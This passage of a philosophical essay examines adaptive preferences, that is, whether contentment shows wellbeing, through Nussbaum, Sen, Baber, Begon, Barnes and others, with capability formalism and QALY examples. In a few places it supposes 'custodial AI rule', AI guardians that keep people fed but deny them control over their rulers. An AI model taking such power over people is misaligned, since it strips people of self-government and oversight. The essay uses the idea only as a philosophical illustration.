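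The effect of lower aspirations on satisfaction is harder to establish. The colostomy patients with no hope of reversal became more satisfied, but perhaps because they got on with learning to live with the bag, not because they wanted less. A person who gives up hope can also become miserable, and doctors consider hopelessness a common symptom of depression. In Andhra Pradesh, the women complained more after the programme raised their expectations, as the argument predicts. Yet they were happy with the improvements and would not have gone back. Someone can demand a clean water supply and still be more satisfied with her life than when she demanded nothing.

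Even if aspirations affect satisfaction in this way, a hedonist, who holds that wellbeing consists only in how people feel, can question whether the measure understates anything. If Jayamma is untroubled by her low wage, the hedonist will say that it harms her only through what it prevents her from buying. Anyone who calls this unrecorded deprivation is assuming that some things are bad for her even if she doesn't mind them, which is the point in dispute. Nussbaum and Sen hold that view. Nussbaum quotes Sen as saying that a person's failure to get the nourishment she needs is important in itself, not only because it makes her dissatisfied.

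For malnutrition and disease, the argument does not depend on settling this dispute. Hungry people die earlier, and a hedonist cares about the pleasant years they lose. Their illnesses will also cause pain later, even if they are cheerful when surveyed. A measure of present satisfaction therefore misses some harm that even a hedonist should recognise. The dispute does matter for political power and equal standing. People under custodial AI rule might be well fed, healthy and long-lived, and lack only control over those who ruled them. Counting that lack as a deprivation if nobody minded it would require accepting that such control matters for its own sake.

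The conclusion is fairly modest. Satisfaction can still matter to welfare, and contentment can still do a deprived person good. If two women are equally malnourished and one is also miserable, the other is surely better off. Nussbaum herself counts it in favour of the Andhra Pradesh programme that the women would not choose to go back to their old way of life.

### Baber's objection

The philosopher H. E. Baber thinks these stories do not describe adapted preferences. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) uses "desire" to mean a felt craving that causes frustration if it goes unsatisfied, and "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, given the relevant information. Someone can therefore prefer a thing without craving it or even having heard of it. A student who signs up for Spanish because he doesn't know Sanskrit exists may still prefer Sanskrit,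 since he would choose it if he knew about it.

Baber ranks Vasanti's options as follows, from best to worst:

1. a home and basic necessities, without beatings
2. a home and basic necessities, with occasional beatings
3. no home or necessities, and no beatings

Vasanti believed she could not have the best of these. Her own family would not normally take back a woman who had left her husband, so she expected to end up on the street. When it turned out that they would take her back, she left. According to Baber, her preferences had not changed, and she had only been mistaken, for good reasons, about what was possible.

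Baber's explanation of Jayamma is similar. She would take a better job at once if offered one, but she can see that women like her don't get better jobs. Having a bad job and being outraged about it is worse than just having the job, so she avoids outrage. The women in Andhra Pradesh also had reason to think that complaining about their dirty water was useless, until the programme showed them otherwise, but they did not like the water.

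Baber contrasts these cases with one in which people's preferences probably did change. Some hostages in a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm became attached to their captors, rejected official help and kept defending the captors after being freed. One later said that her values had changed in the vault. The hostages were not eager to be rescued, whereas Vasanti and the village women took opportunities when they came.

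The fox would jump for the grapes if they came within reach. Elster takes this as a sign that the fox's preference was unstable and had merely adapted to what he could get, while Baber thinks it shows that the fox had preferred the grapes all along and had only stopped yearning for them.

Baber's account explains very well why Vasanti decided to stay. It also avoids suggesting that poor women don't know what is good for them, an insulting idea that can be read into Nussbaum's words. Baber points out that Nussbaum had not discussed ideas of rights with Jayamma before concluding that Jayamma seemed to lack the concept. Robeyns reports a similar warning from the philosopher Serene Khader that observers may mistake a lack of options for a state of mind.

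Nussbaum could reply that information is only part of what these women gained. She quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable seller and member of SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, who made videos of poor women doing things that their viewers had thought impossible. Datania said the videos gave other women the confidence to try to change their own lives. But a woman can also come to believe from other videos that she deserves to be beaten, and she might then choose differently. To decide which choices show what she "really" preferred, we have to decide which state of mind is the right one for choosing, and Nussbaum thinks this already requires a view about the value of self-respect. She makes this criticism of the economist John Harsanyi, who defined a person's true preferences as those she would have with full information, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind.

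Nussbaum can also agree with much of what Baber says. She notes that a woman who believes schooling is not for people like her may still want a flourishing life. That general preference is sound, but her preference for little schooling rests on a false belief and works against it. So Baber is right about what the woman wants in general, even though her particular wants have adjusted to her circumstances, as Nussbaum says.

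Even if Baber is right, the argument against measuring wellbeing by satisfaction still holds. If Jayamma has suppressed her frustration, a satisfaction survey won't show that she would leave the kiln tomorrow for a better job. Baber agrees that such women are badly off and that a theory based on felt desire fails to show it, but she disagrees with Nussbaum about the remedy. Baber would ask what people would choose if they had better options, and Nussbaum would also ask whether they have what every person is entitled to.

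### The psychology of adaptation

Philosophers usually treat adaptation as a problem, while psychologists have often studied it as a way people recover. Teschl and Comim (2005), in *Adaptive Preferences and Capabilities*, compare the two literatures and conclude that Sen and Nussbaum took too narrow a view of adaptation, which can be good or bad for the person. The dialysis patients who mostly had pleasant days had not necessarily given up on anything they could have had, and their lives would have been worse if they had kept grieving for their kidneys.

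Teschl and Comim do not think this answers the criticism of satisfaction surveys. They suggest instead using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "objective happiness", which researchers calculate from people's feelings at many separate moments, as an approach closer to Sen's concerns. Kahneman accepted that people's standards for being satisfied with their pleasures may rise or fall with their circumstances, but he did not think that an experience stops being pleasant or unpleasant just because it has become routine. He observed that breakfast stays enjoyable and that shaving cuts still hurt a man who cuts himself every morning.

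If he is right, momentary reports would reflect some of what the women in Nussbaum's examples no longer complained about. Jayamma's back would still ache at the kiln, and the malnourished women would still feel tired. The reports would be less likely to reflect Jayamma's unequal pay, because she feels nothing in particular about it while she works. The method avoids the effect of a lowered standard for judging one's life, but it can't detect a loss that no longer causes any feeling.

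Teschl and Comim also mention research by Olson and Schober on the "happy poor", people in long-term poverty who report being satisfied. Olson and Schober distinguish help that builds people's ability to cope from help in kind, such as food. They suggest that help in kind makes people more satisfied with their circumstances and gives them no motive to change them. Custodial AI rule would consist largely of help in kind, so if Olson and Schober are right, it might make people more content with their position.

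### Feeling better, wanting less and finding it acceptable

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three different changes as one. A person may come to feel better about a loss, stop wanting what she has lost, or come to judge her situation acceptable. The table applies these distinctions to the women in Nussbaum's examples, mostly as she describes them.

| Case | Did she feel bad about it? | Did she want it to change? | Did she think it a wrong? |
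|---|---|---|---|
| Vasanti during her marriage | Yes | Yes | No, it was part of a wife's lot |
| Jayamma | Apparently not | Not actively, though Baber thinks she would have taken a better job at once | No |
| Women in Andhra Pradesh before the programme | Apparently not | Not actively | No |
| The same women afterwards | Yes, about what was still missing | Yes | Yes |

Vasanti accepted her situation as normal without ever getting used to the pain. Conversely, a prisoner may sleep well and enjoy his work in the library while still believing that his sentence is unjust and wanting to go home. If his life satisfaction has recovered, we learn something about how he feels, but we can't conclude that he has stopped wanting to leave or now accepts his imprisonment.

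A change in what people judge acceptable can change how they feel. Nussbaum quotes a story by Rabindranath Tagore in which a wife recalls a doctor's anger at the filthy women's quarters of her husband's house. The doctor thought the rooms must constantly pain the women. The wife says he was wrong, because people with little regard for themselves do not see neglect as unjust, and so it does not hurt them. A paralysed man, by contrast, may feel better simply because he is no longer in shock, without changing his view of whether his town should have more ramps.

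A survey can also measure one of these things when it is meant to measure another. Baber discusses polls that asked women whether a husband is ever justified in beating his wife. In Nigeria, the share who said yes fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. She suspects that many of these women were reporting the local rules rather than their own moral opinion, and that few of them wanted to be beaten. Education and household wealth predicted disapproval most consistently. Baber thinks this is because educated women are more likely to know that people elsewhere live by other rules, and so can ask whether their own are right.

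## When an adapted preference is a defect

Nearly everyone's preferences have adapted to some limit, so adaptation alone can't be a reason to ignore a person's contentment. A critic who doubts a slave's contentment but accepts a dentist's has to explain what is wrong with the slave's preference in particular. Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether an adapted preference is defective, and these tests lead to different conclusions about the same people.

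### Four tests

Elster considers a preference defective if someone formed it because an option was out of reach, through a process they neither controlled nor noticed. Like Nussbaum, the philosopher Ben Colburn thinks this test counts too many preferences as defective. He points out that people don't usually make themselves hungry on purpose, yet nobody distrusts the desire for food.

Colburn's own version covers only preferences that depend on their real cause staying hidden. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon illustrates this with a woman who once hoped to be a scientist. If she learns that she changed her plans because she had more talent for something else, she can accept that reason and carry on. But if a sexist teacher subtly undermined her and she finds out, she can't accept his reason, that women are not cut out for science. She must then either find a better reason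 for her present career or doubt that she wants it.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many of the preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test is reflective endorsement, which means that a preference is sound if the person would keep it after informed reflection, even if she never noticed it forming. It is hard to say how much reflection the test should require. A little is not enough, because a person can think calmly about an irrational preference and still endorse it. But if she had to know everything relevant about every alternative, nobody could pass. Bruckner recognises both problems and accepts that the idea needs more work.

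Nussbaum judges a preference by what it is for, using a list of central capabilities that includes bodily health, freedom of movement and practical reason (the ability to plan one's own life). When a society decides what its members are owed, a habitual preference to go without something on the list does not count, while an equally habitual preference to have it does. Terlazzo (2014) argues in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* that Nussbaum relies on examples and never states the principle behind them. On a broad reading, a preference is defective whenever it fails to recognise the value of something on the list. A narrower reading also requires that the person has suffered deprivation and that the deprivation was unjust, as was the case for everyone in Nussbaum's examples.

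Serene Khader combines content and history. On her test, a preference is adaptive in the objectionable sense if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it under conditions that are bad for flourishing.
3. It would probably change under better conditions.

The requirement about conditions excludes some preferences that a test based only on content might count as defects. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, compares someone who enters a religious order with a woman in a patriarchal society, both of whom prefer to live without material comforts. The first person had other options and was under no pressure, so we have less reason to doubt their preference.

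### The fox, the teacher, the slave and the prisoner

The tests are easiest to compare on the same four cases. The fox is the one in the fable, except that he can find other food. The teacher broke her neck at 25 and is now 45. She uses a wheelchair, teaches mathematics, says her life is good and would refuse a cure. The slave grew up on his master's estate. He loves his master, who is kind, and says he would rather belong to him than be free. The prisoner is 60 and has served 35 years of a life sentence. His parents are dead, he runs the prison library, and he no longer wants release.

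| Case | Causal history | Reflective endorsement | Content | Khader's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | Defective | Defective, if he has a false belief about the grapes | Sound | Sound |
| Teacher | Depends on how she came to it | Sound | Sound, if mobility includes getting about by wheelchair | Sound, if she can flourish without walking |
| Slave | Defective, unless he cultivated it deliberately | Possibly sound | Defective | Defective, if he would come to want freedom after living with it |
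| Prisoner | Depends on whether he knows why he stopped wanting release | Possibly sound | Defective on the broad reading; on the narrow one, only if his imprisonment is unjust | Depends on whether he would change his mind outside |

The fox would stop calling the grapes sour if he understood that he does so only because he can't reach them. His preference therefore fails Elster's test and Colburn's version of it. But he can live well without grapes and has no right to them, so Nussbaum and Khader have no reason to object. Bruckner points out that the fable can be read in two ways. If the fox wrongly believes the grapes are sour, he needs correcting. If his tastes have changed, so that grapes this sweet are now too sour for him, he isn't mistaken about them and might well endorse his new taste.

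The teacher may have spent several years working out what she could still do and chosen mathematics because she loved it, or she may have lost interest in her old life without noticing and explained this to herself afterwards. Elster would accept her preference in the first case and distrust it in the second, even if she now gives the same answer in both, for equally good reasons. Colburn would distrust it in the second case only if she couldn't keep it after learning where it came from.

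The teacher's preference does well on reflective endorsement, because she has lived both with and without the use of her legs. Someone born paralysed has lived only one of these lives, but so has nearly everyone who can walk. If that lack of experience disqualifies the paralysed person's preference, it should also disqualify the preferences of most people who can walk.

Nussbaum's test leaves some doubt about the teacher's refusal of a cure. If the central capability is walking, she seems to be turning down something on Nussbaum's list, but if it is getting where she wants to go, a wheelchair and enough ramps may provide it. Nussbaum would also let people decline the opportunities on her list. If doctors could restore the use of the teacher's legs, she would have the opportunity to walk and be choosing not to take it, like someone with plenty of food who fasts. An actual refusal would also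 be better evidence than the hypothetical one she gives now. It would satisfy Elster's partial test, that the person is free to do the thing or not, though a habit formed when there was no cure could still influence her choice.

The slave's love for his master is separate from his wish to remain a slave, since a person can love someone and still object to being his property. The wish to remain a slave conflicts with several of Nussbaum's central capabilities, however kind the master is. The two tests that look only at the person's psychology are less reliable here. If the slave taught himself to love his position because he saw no way out, he changed his preference deliberately, which Elster contrasts with adaptive preference. If he grew up believing that he is a servant by nature, he might endorse his preference even after much thought. Begon makes the same point about a woman who accepts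 a whole set of sexist beliefs. Her acceptance of having no political rights fits her other beliefs about women, so she would stand by her reasons even if someone spelled them out.

Bruckner could reply that the slave is not well informed until he knows what a free life is like. That would help, but Bruckner did not settle how much the slave has to know. If reading about freedom is enough, the slave may count as well informed. If he has to have lived as a free man, many ordinary preferences also fail to be well informed, including a farmer's wish to stay on the only farm he has known.

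Khader would ask what the slave would want after living under better conditions. The question is sensible, but often nobody can answer it until the conditions change. The same would be true for people who had only ever lived under an AI guardian. A slave who still wanted a master after ten years of freedom would be another problem for this test. His preference would meet the criteria about flourishing and origin but apparently not the one about change, yet most people would still think something was wrong with it.

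The prisoner is the hardest of the four cases. If he has decided that hoping for release only makes him miserable, he knows why he gave up hope and can accept the reason. He remembers life outside, though only as it was 35 years ago. His preference conflicts with Nussbaum's list, since he has come to accept life without freedom of movement or much control over how he lives. But if he committed murder and deserves his sentence, the deprivation may be just, and on the narrower reading his preference is sound. That reading seems right about what the state owes him, but it doesn't help us tell whether he is well off, because his life in the cell is the same whether or not he is guilty.

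Khader's condition about change is also hard to apply to him. Suppose he gets a flat and a pension and still wants to go back after six months. He may simply prefer the library, or prison may have damaged his ability to live anywhere else, as it seems to have done to some long-term prisoners. In the second case, his steady preference for prison would be part of the harm.

Khader's test comes closest to what most people would say about these cases. Under it, the fox's preference is not a defect, the teacher's need not be one, and the slave's usually is. But the test depends on an account of basic flourishing, and disabled people have often objected to other people's accounts of flourishing.

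### The objection from disability

According to Begon, many disabled people do more than report that they are satisfied. Some refuse cures, march in Disability Pride parades or argue for the right to have disabled children. A sceptic can explain all of this as adaptation, in which people who have lost something valuable persuade themselves that they didn't need it.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that this explanation is circular. To call the teacher's preference adaptive in Nussbaum's sense, the sceptic must show that her options were limited and that she came to prefer something worse than what she lost. The dispute is about whether a life with paralysis is worse, and the reports of paralysed people are some of the best evidence about that. A sceptic who rejects those reports because paralysis is bad can't use the lack of reliable favourable reports to show that it is bad.

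The sceptic could use the same argument to dismiss favourable testimony from any disadvantaged minority. Suppose a gay man in a hostile town says he is glad to be gay. He has fewer possible partners than his straight neighbours, and his parents no longer speak to him. The sceptic could say that he has made the best of an inferior life because he can't change it. The happier the man sounds, the more completely he would seem to have adapted. Yet few people today would dismiss his testimony for that reason. This is why Barnes compares disability with sex and sexuality. Being female or gay can make life harder, but we don't usually take this as a reason to distrust someone who is content to be either.

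The sceptic also seldom applies his argument to the majority. A sighted man who says he would hate to be blind has never been blind, and his tastes have adapted to seeing. Barnes, quoted by Begon, warns that misapplying the idea of adaptive preferences to disability "can simply entrench pre-existing biases". Disbelieving people who already struggle to get a hearing also wrongs them as sources of knowledge, which philosophers call epistemic injustice.

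*Disability, Minority, and Difference* (Barnes 2009) sets out a view on which disability is in no way sub-optimal, although it can still be a harm in a restricted sense. One way to reconcile these claims is that a deaf woman can miss music and birdsong without having a worse life overall. Barnes later named her position the "mere-difference" view. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, she complains that her critics pay too little attention to the special problems of knowledge in philosophical debates about disability. Ordinary language at least leaves room for her view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* observes that people don't treat "harmless disability" as a contradiction in terms.

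Barnes's argument is a strong objection to dismissing testimony wholesale, but it does not show that disability leaves people no worse off. The teacher knows better than anyone else whether her life is good and whether she wants to change it. But if she says that paralysis has made her no worse off, she is comparing her life with one in which she reached 45 still able to walk, and nobody has direct knowledge of that life. Her opinion on the comparison deserves at least as much weight as a walker's, but neither can settle the matter by reporting how they feel.

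An individual's report may also be distorted, whatever is true of the group. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that autonomy-based and wellbeing-based accounts of adaptive preferences both rule out blanket claims that adaptation has distorted how disabled people rate their lives, including those that some disability bioethicists make. Anyone who alleges a distortion therefore has to find it in a particular person's preference.

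Barnes has suggested two ways to do this. In earlier work she distinguished preferences that come from facts about who a person is, such as her sex or her disability, from those that come from mistreatment. This distinction would count the slave's preference as a defect, but not the teacher's. Begon objects that the two sources are often mixed. A deaf child's school may spend so long teaching him to lip-read and speak that he misses much of the rest of his education. If he grows up thinking that education isn't important, the cause is partly his deafness and partly the school.

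In 2016 Barnes proposed looking for a clear mismatch between the preference and the rest of the person's life, including what makes her anxious or afraid. A woman who says she wants to stay with a violent husband but dreads hearing his key in the door would show this mismatch. Begon replies that someone who has thoroughly absorbed a milder form of oppression may feel no such conflict. The slave with a kind master could easily pass this test. People also get anxious about things they rightly want, such as a new baby or a demanding job.

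### Welfare and entitlement

Begon keeps the idea of adaptive preferences because, like Sen, she doesn't think a lack of complaints shows that nobody has been wronged. She wants an account that recognizes wrongs people don't complain about, but doesn't treat disabled or poor people as irrational. She thinks much of the dispute comes from using one term for two different faults.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* calls a preference "well-being adaptive" if it is a poor guide to the person's own interests. The person would be better off giving it up and getting what they then wanted. A preference is "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. A hostage who loves her captor has a preference of both kinds. The fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach has a preference that is only well-being adaptive, since he would be better off wanting and reaching the grapes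 but has no right to them.

The famine widows in Sen's example may show the reverse. Begon takes up Khader's point that a widow can have good reasons to accept going hungry. She may care more about her children than herself, or expect them to look after her when she is old. Given her circumstances, her preference may serve her interests well. But a government could not conclude from her preference that she is owed less food, or that other widows are, including those with no children to feed.

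Begon's account is a good answer to the charge that critics of adaptation insult the people they discuss. A deaf man who will never get meaningful work may sensibly decide that work doesn't matter and put his energy into other things. Begon would not call him irrational, but she would not let his view decide whether deaf people are entitled to work. Like Baber, she separates what people choose from what they would prefer if they had better options, a distinction she draws in her later chapter. A disabled student who sensibly turns down a university because its buildings and staff make life difficult for her may still want to attend an accessible one.

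Begon considers Nussbaum's way of identifying justice-adaptive preferences circular. Nussbaum draws up her list of opportunities partly by asking which ones people with reliable preferences would agree on, but she counts preferences as reliable only if they favour what is on the list. Begon instead counts people's rejection of an opportunity only if they have had that opportunity. For example, a woman's view that earning her own living is unimportant counts if she has had the chance to do so, but not otherwise.

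It is unclear how this test applies to the teacher and the prisoner, because Begon words it in two ways. She says in one place that a preference is suspect if the person formed it while lacking a central capability, and in another that it is excluded only if the person never experienced the opportunity. The prisoner was free until he was 25 and stopped wanting freedom while in prison, so his preference is suspect on the first wording and acceptable on the second. The same may be true of the teacher, if her paralysis counts as the loss of a central capability. The first wording seems to fit the prisoner better, because over 35 years a man can forget what he valued about freedom.

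Begon thinks most disabilities don't take away central capabilities once society removes the barriers. Deaf and blind people can use their senses fully without having all five. Chronic pain and severe paralysis are different, because no change in attitudes or buildings would remove the loss. If a severely paralysed man said mobility was unimportant to a good human life, she would not let him veto it as an entitlement for everyone else. But he might be right about his own life. He may have knowingly turned to more intellectual pleasures, and getting his mobility back might not make him better off. She expects few people in his position to say mobility doesn't matter, though she knew of no research on whether they do.

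Her distinction, however, doesn't settle whether the contented slave has a good life, which anyone trying to measure welfare needs to know. His contentment doesn't show that he deserves to be a slave. If he can't escape, loving his master may be in his interests, but that means only that loving his master is better for him than hating him.

### Whether adaptation explains anything

The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks it is a mistake to concentrate on adaptation. He takes no position on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are bad, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive.

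In an invented example, two men live alone in cabins without electricity, miles from a doctor, and both love it. One gave up a good job in the city to live there. The other could never afford to live anywhere else and came to like it. Under each of the main theories of welfare, how good each man's life is depends on something other than whether he adapted, though adaptation might appear to be the reason if only the second man's life seems bad.

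A hedonist counts only how the men feel, so if they enjoy their days equally, their lives are equally good. On a theory that welfare is getting what one wants, both men also do well. If the theory requires those wants to be informed, the second man's might not count, because he has never lived anywhere else. But the same would be true of a rich man who inherited his cabin and never wondered about other places, and he has not adapted to restricted options. On an objective list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. If company and medical care are on the list, both men are worse off for lacking them.

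As with Jayamma's low wage, a hedonist can agree with every fact about how the slave's preference formed and still say that the slave is doing well.

People who value autonomy may reply that a life goes well only if the person lives by values that are really her own, so the history of her preferences does matter. Dorsey could answer that the fault is then a lack of autonomy rather than adaptation. The teacher may have adapted with complete autonomy, and a man may lack autonomy without having adapted, because an advertiser gave him a taste for something he had plenty of.

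Even if Dorsey is right about what makes a life bad, adaptation can still make a person's contentment weaker evidence of how well his life suits him. If a man praises the only restaurant he has ever eaten in, a visitor learns little about the food, because the man would probably have praised a mediocre restaurant too. The restaurant may still be excellent. In the same way, a slave's contentment is weak evidence that slavery suits him better than freedom would, but this doesn't show that slavery suits him badly. To show that, a critic needs a separate argument about what slavery does to him or takes from him.

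### Doubting a preference and overriding it

Critics often object that Nussbaum's approach and others like it are paternalistic, meaning that they interfere with people's choices for their own good. An official who decides that a woman's preference is defective might feel entitled to decide for her. The history of disability gives reasons to worry about this, since doctors and relatives have often thought they knew better than disabled people how to run disabled people's lives.

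The usual reply is that we can doubt a preference without overriding it. Begon notes that most supporters of the capabilities approach think forcing someone to take an opportunity would either defeat its purpose or violate her autonomy. A doctor who wonders whether the teacher has adapted too readily can tell her about a new treatment and answer her questions, but he has no grounds to operate if she says no.

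Terlazzo thinks this reply covers only one of two kinds of respect. A government shows what she calls primary recognition respect by letting people live by their own convictions, and the freedom to refuse protects this. It fails to show secondary recognition respect if its official list implies that some people's convictions have no value. Even if nobody forces an ascetic to do anything, the state may have declared his idea of a good life mistaken. She thinks an acceptable account of adaptive preferences has to provide for both kinds of respect, and that Nussbaum's provides only for the first.

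This is a real drawback, but most governments already accept some of it. A state that provides schools and hospitals has taken a view about what is good for people, and some of its citizens disagree. The drawback is also much less serious than that of coercion. And if a government never questioned anyone's contentment, it would fail people like Jayamma at the brick kiln.

Offering a choice works differently in each of the human cases. The teacher can hear about a cure and refuse it. A parole board that doubts whether the prisoner really wants to stay could arrange a month in a hostel and let him return if he hated it. The slave can't choose to remain owned after abolition, but the reasons for abolition don't depend on knowing his interests better than he does. Legal slavery would also bind people who hate it, and his consent can't authorise his master to own them. After abolition he could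 stay on the estate as a paid servant, and leave if he changed his mind.

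## The gap between satisfaction and capabilities

If contentment is weak evidence of how well someone's life suits them, measuring welfare requires other evidence. In *Commodities and Capabilities*, Sen proposed looking at what a person can do or be. Economists had usually looked at people's wealth or their utility, meaning their happiness or how far they got what they wanted.

### From goods to possible lives

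Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, set out Sen's formal version step by step. It begins with x, the goods a person has. Goods have characteristics (a bicycle provides transport, a loaf provides calories), and c(x) stands for the characteristics of everything she has. She uses them in some way, f, and the result is b, a list of her functionings, such as getting to work or being well nourished:

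b = f(c(x))

Let F be all the ways of using goods that are open to her, and X all the bundles of goods she could get. Her capability set, Q, contains every list of functionings she could reach by combining something in F with something in X:

Q = {f(c(x)), for every f in F and every x in X}

She will live only one of these lives, but all of them are within her reach.

In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) imagines two people with identical bicycles, one of whom is disabled and can't get around as the other can. They have the same x and the same c(x), but F differs. If the disabled person has come to terms with this and is content, a measure of utility will not fully reflect that he can't move about freely. In the formula, help could increase either x or F. An adapted car adds to a wheelchair user's goods, while lower kerbs enlarge F without giving her any goods.

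The capability set Q is a set of combinations, not a list of separate abilities. A woman may be able to take a job or look after her mother, but not both. A checklist would include both abilities, but her capability set contains two possible lives, one in which she takes the job and one in which she looks after her mother.

To compare lives, Sen also needs a valuation function, v(b), which turns the list of functionings into a single number. *Sen on well-being* (2011), a commentary on his work, identifies the choice of relative values as one of the central problems. Happiness can be one of the functionings. Suppose the hillwalker's accident lowers her happiness from 8 to 7 and her mobility from 9 to 3, using invented scores out of 10. If v weights the two equally, her average falls from 8.5 to 5, while a measure of happiness alone would fall by one point.

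Basu and López-Calva point out that in one formal version of the capability approach, a person's capability can grow while her utility falls. A man just released from a long prison sentence might be an example, since he can live in many more ways than before but may be more miserable than he was in his cell.

### Fasting and starving

Economists have usually valued a set of options by the best thing in it. On that view, Sen notes, a shopper who loses every option except the one she would have chosen anyway is as well off as before. Sen disagrees. His best-known example, from his 1985 lectures on the standard of living, published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), compares two people who are starving and equally undernourished. One is too poor to buy food, while the other is fasting for religious reasons and could eat.

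Sen suggests two ways to record the difference. An assessor can give some value to the options a person doesn't take, while still giving special importance to the life she actually leads. Or the assessor can describe that life more fully, so that going without food when it is available counts as a different functioning from going without because there is none. Sen calls functionings described this way "refined".

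The same reasoning applies to a man who spends every evening at home and then comes under a curfew. He spends his evenings as before, and his answers to a satisfaction survey may not change. In terms of refined functionings, however, his situation has changed because he no longer stays in by choice.

The fasting example is less decisive than it may seem. The starving woman is probably frightened and can't choose to eat if she becomes dangerously ill, while the faster expects to eat again and finds meaning in his fast. These differences explain some of our sense that he is better off, and a hedonist can count them too. The curfew example lacks most of them, and the loss that remains looks much smaller. Sen himself thinks it is largely right to judge living standards by functionings, and says only that it is "not absurd" to see some loss when unused options disappear.

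### Wellbeing and agency

A person can also have goals that do her no good. In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen treats wellbeing and agency as two ways of seeing a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. Agency here concerns how far she achieves her goals, whatever they are. In *The Tanner Lectures on Human Values*, he gives the example of someone who sacrifices a great deal, perhaps even her life, in a successful fight for a cause. She may achieve a great deal as an agent without a comparable gain in wellbeing.

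Sen makes a related distinction between sympathy and commitment. If a neighbour's misery makes a woman miserable too, her concern for him is sympathy, and helping him also improves her own wellbeing. If she helps him even though it leaves her worse off overall, she is acting from commitment.

A satisfaction score can mix all of this together. Suppose the hillwalker spends her evenings at council meetings for two years and wins new ramps for her town. She is proud and exhausted, and rates her life at 6. Now suppose the council builds the ramps without asking anyone. She has her evenings free and rates her life at 7. Her mobility is the same in both cases. In the second, she reports more wellbeing but has no part in the decision.

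Two of Nussbaum's central capabilities protect this part of life. Practical reason includes forming one's own idea of a good life and thinking critically about how to plan for it. Control over one's environment includes taking part in the political choices that govern one's life, and, on the material side, holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others. A life sentence takes away a great deal of both capabilities, while paralysis need not take away much of either if the polling station and the office have ramps. The English prisoners' complaints seem to match this loss fairly well, since even those who had served longest still minded following other people's rules.

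### How far the two measures agree

Researchers have turned Sen's idea into questionnaires. The ICECAP-A, for adults, covers stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Respondents choose one of four levels for each, and researchers combine the answers into a score where 1 means full capability.

*Estimating the monetary value of health and capability well-being* (Himmler, van Exel and Brouwer, 2020) compared these scores with life satisfaction among 1,373 people in the UK aged 18 to 65. On average, they rated their lives 6.4 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible) and scored 0.75 for capability. Among people with similar incomes, jobs and other characteristics, those who scored 0.1 higher for capability rated their lives about 0.6 points higher.

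Capability was more closely related to life satisfaction than health was. A difference of one standard deviation in capability was associated with a difference of about 1.2 points in life satisfaction, compared with less than 0.6 points for a difference of one standard deviation in health. The model with capability accounted for 56% of the variation in satisfaction, and the model with health for 33%. Because the capability model also includes income and other characteristics, capability alone can account for at most 56% of the variation, so its simple correlation with satisfaction is at most 0.75, the square root of 0.56.

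That is strong agreement for survey data, but individuals can still differ a lot. The model's predictions of people's satisfaction were typically off by about 1.3 points. We can also learn little from the sample about people who have adapted to a severe loss. If 20 of the 1,373 people had very little freedom and were perfectly content, they would make up 1.5% of the sample and hardly alter the overall relationship.

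Part of the agreement may come from the method. The ICECAP-A includes a question about enjoyment, which overlaps with satisfaction. Both measures also rely on the respondent's own judgement, so a cheerful man may overrate both his life and his independence. A woman who has never made a decision without her husband's permission may consider herself independent because she can't picture anything more. Her answers on the two measures would then agree, but neither would show her lack of independence.

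*An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A* reports that, in the general population, ICECAP-A scores reflected people's sense of their own freedom slightly more closely than measures of health and happiness did. This suggests that the questionnaire picks up something a happiness question partly misses. But scores did not differ by how deprived people's local area was. Living in a poor area may not reduce a particular person's capabilities much, or people there may have come to expect less and answered accordingly. An assessor could tell these explanations apart by checking some capabilities independently of the questionnaire, such as whether a respondent has money of her own, a bus she can board and a vote she can cast in private.

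### What a cure is worth

Health services have to take a position on this because they decide which treatments to pay for. Many compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in a state rated at 0.5 counts as half a QALY. Patients typically describe their own health on a questionnaire, and analysts convert the description into a rating using values from the general public.

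Patients usually rate their own condition higher than members of the public who imagine having it. Most healthy people don't foresee how far they would adapt. They think mainly about what an illness would take away, while a patient's day also contains work, children and meals. Patients may also have changed what they mean by a given rating.

The study of dialysis patients shows how large the difference can be, although it measured mood rather than the health ratings used for QALYs. Its data provide three estimates, on a scale from −2 to 2, of how much better someone would feel without kidney disease.

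| Whose figures | On dialysis | Without kidney disease | Gain from a cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people, who imagine dialysis and report their own mood | −0.38 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| Patients, who report their own mood and imagine health | 0.70 | 1.16 | 0.46 |
| Each group's report of its own mood | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

By the first row, a cure would do more than nine times as much good as by the last.

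Using patients' ratings instead of the public's can also reverse a decision between treatments. Suppose the public rates a condition at 0.5 and patients rate it at 0.7. One treatment cures a patient who has 20 years to live. Another extends a different patient's life by 10 years but doesn't cure the condition.

| Treatment | QALYs by the public's rating | QALYs by the patients' rating |
|---|---|---|
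| Cure, 20 years | (1 − 0.5) × 20 = 10 | (1 − 0.7) × 20 = 6 |
| Ten more years with the condition | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

The cure does twice as much good under the public's rating, but the second treatment does more good under the patients' rating. Patients who report that their lives are good therefore make it harder to justify paying for a cure and easier to justify keeping them alive. Because both effects follow from the same rating, a patients' group can't ask for the higher rating in one case and the lower in the other.

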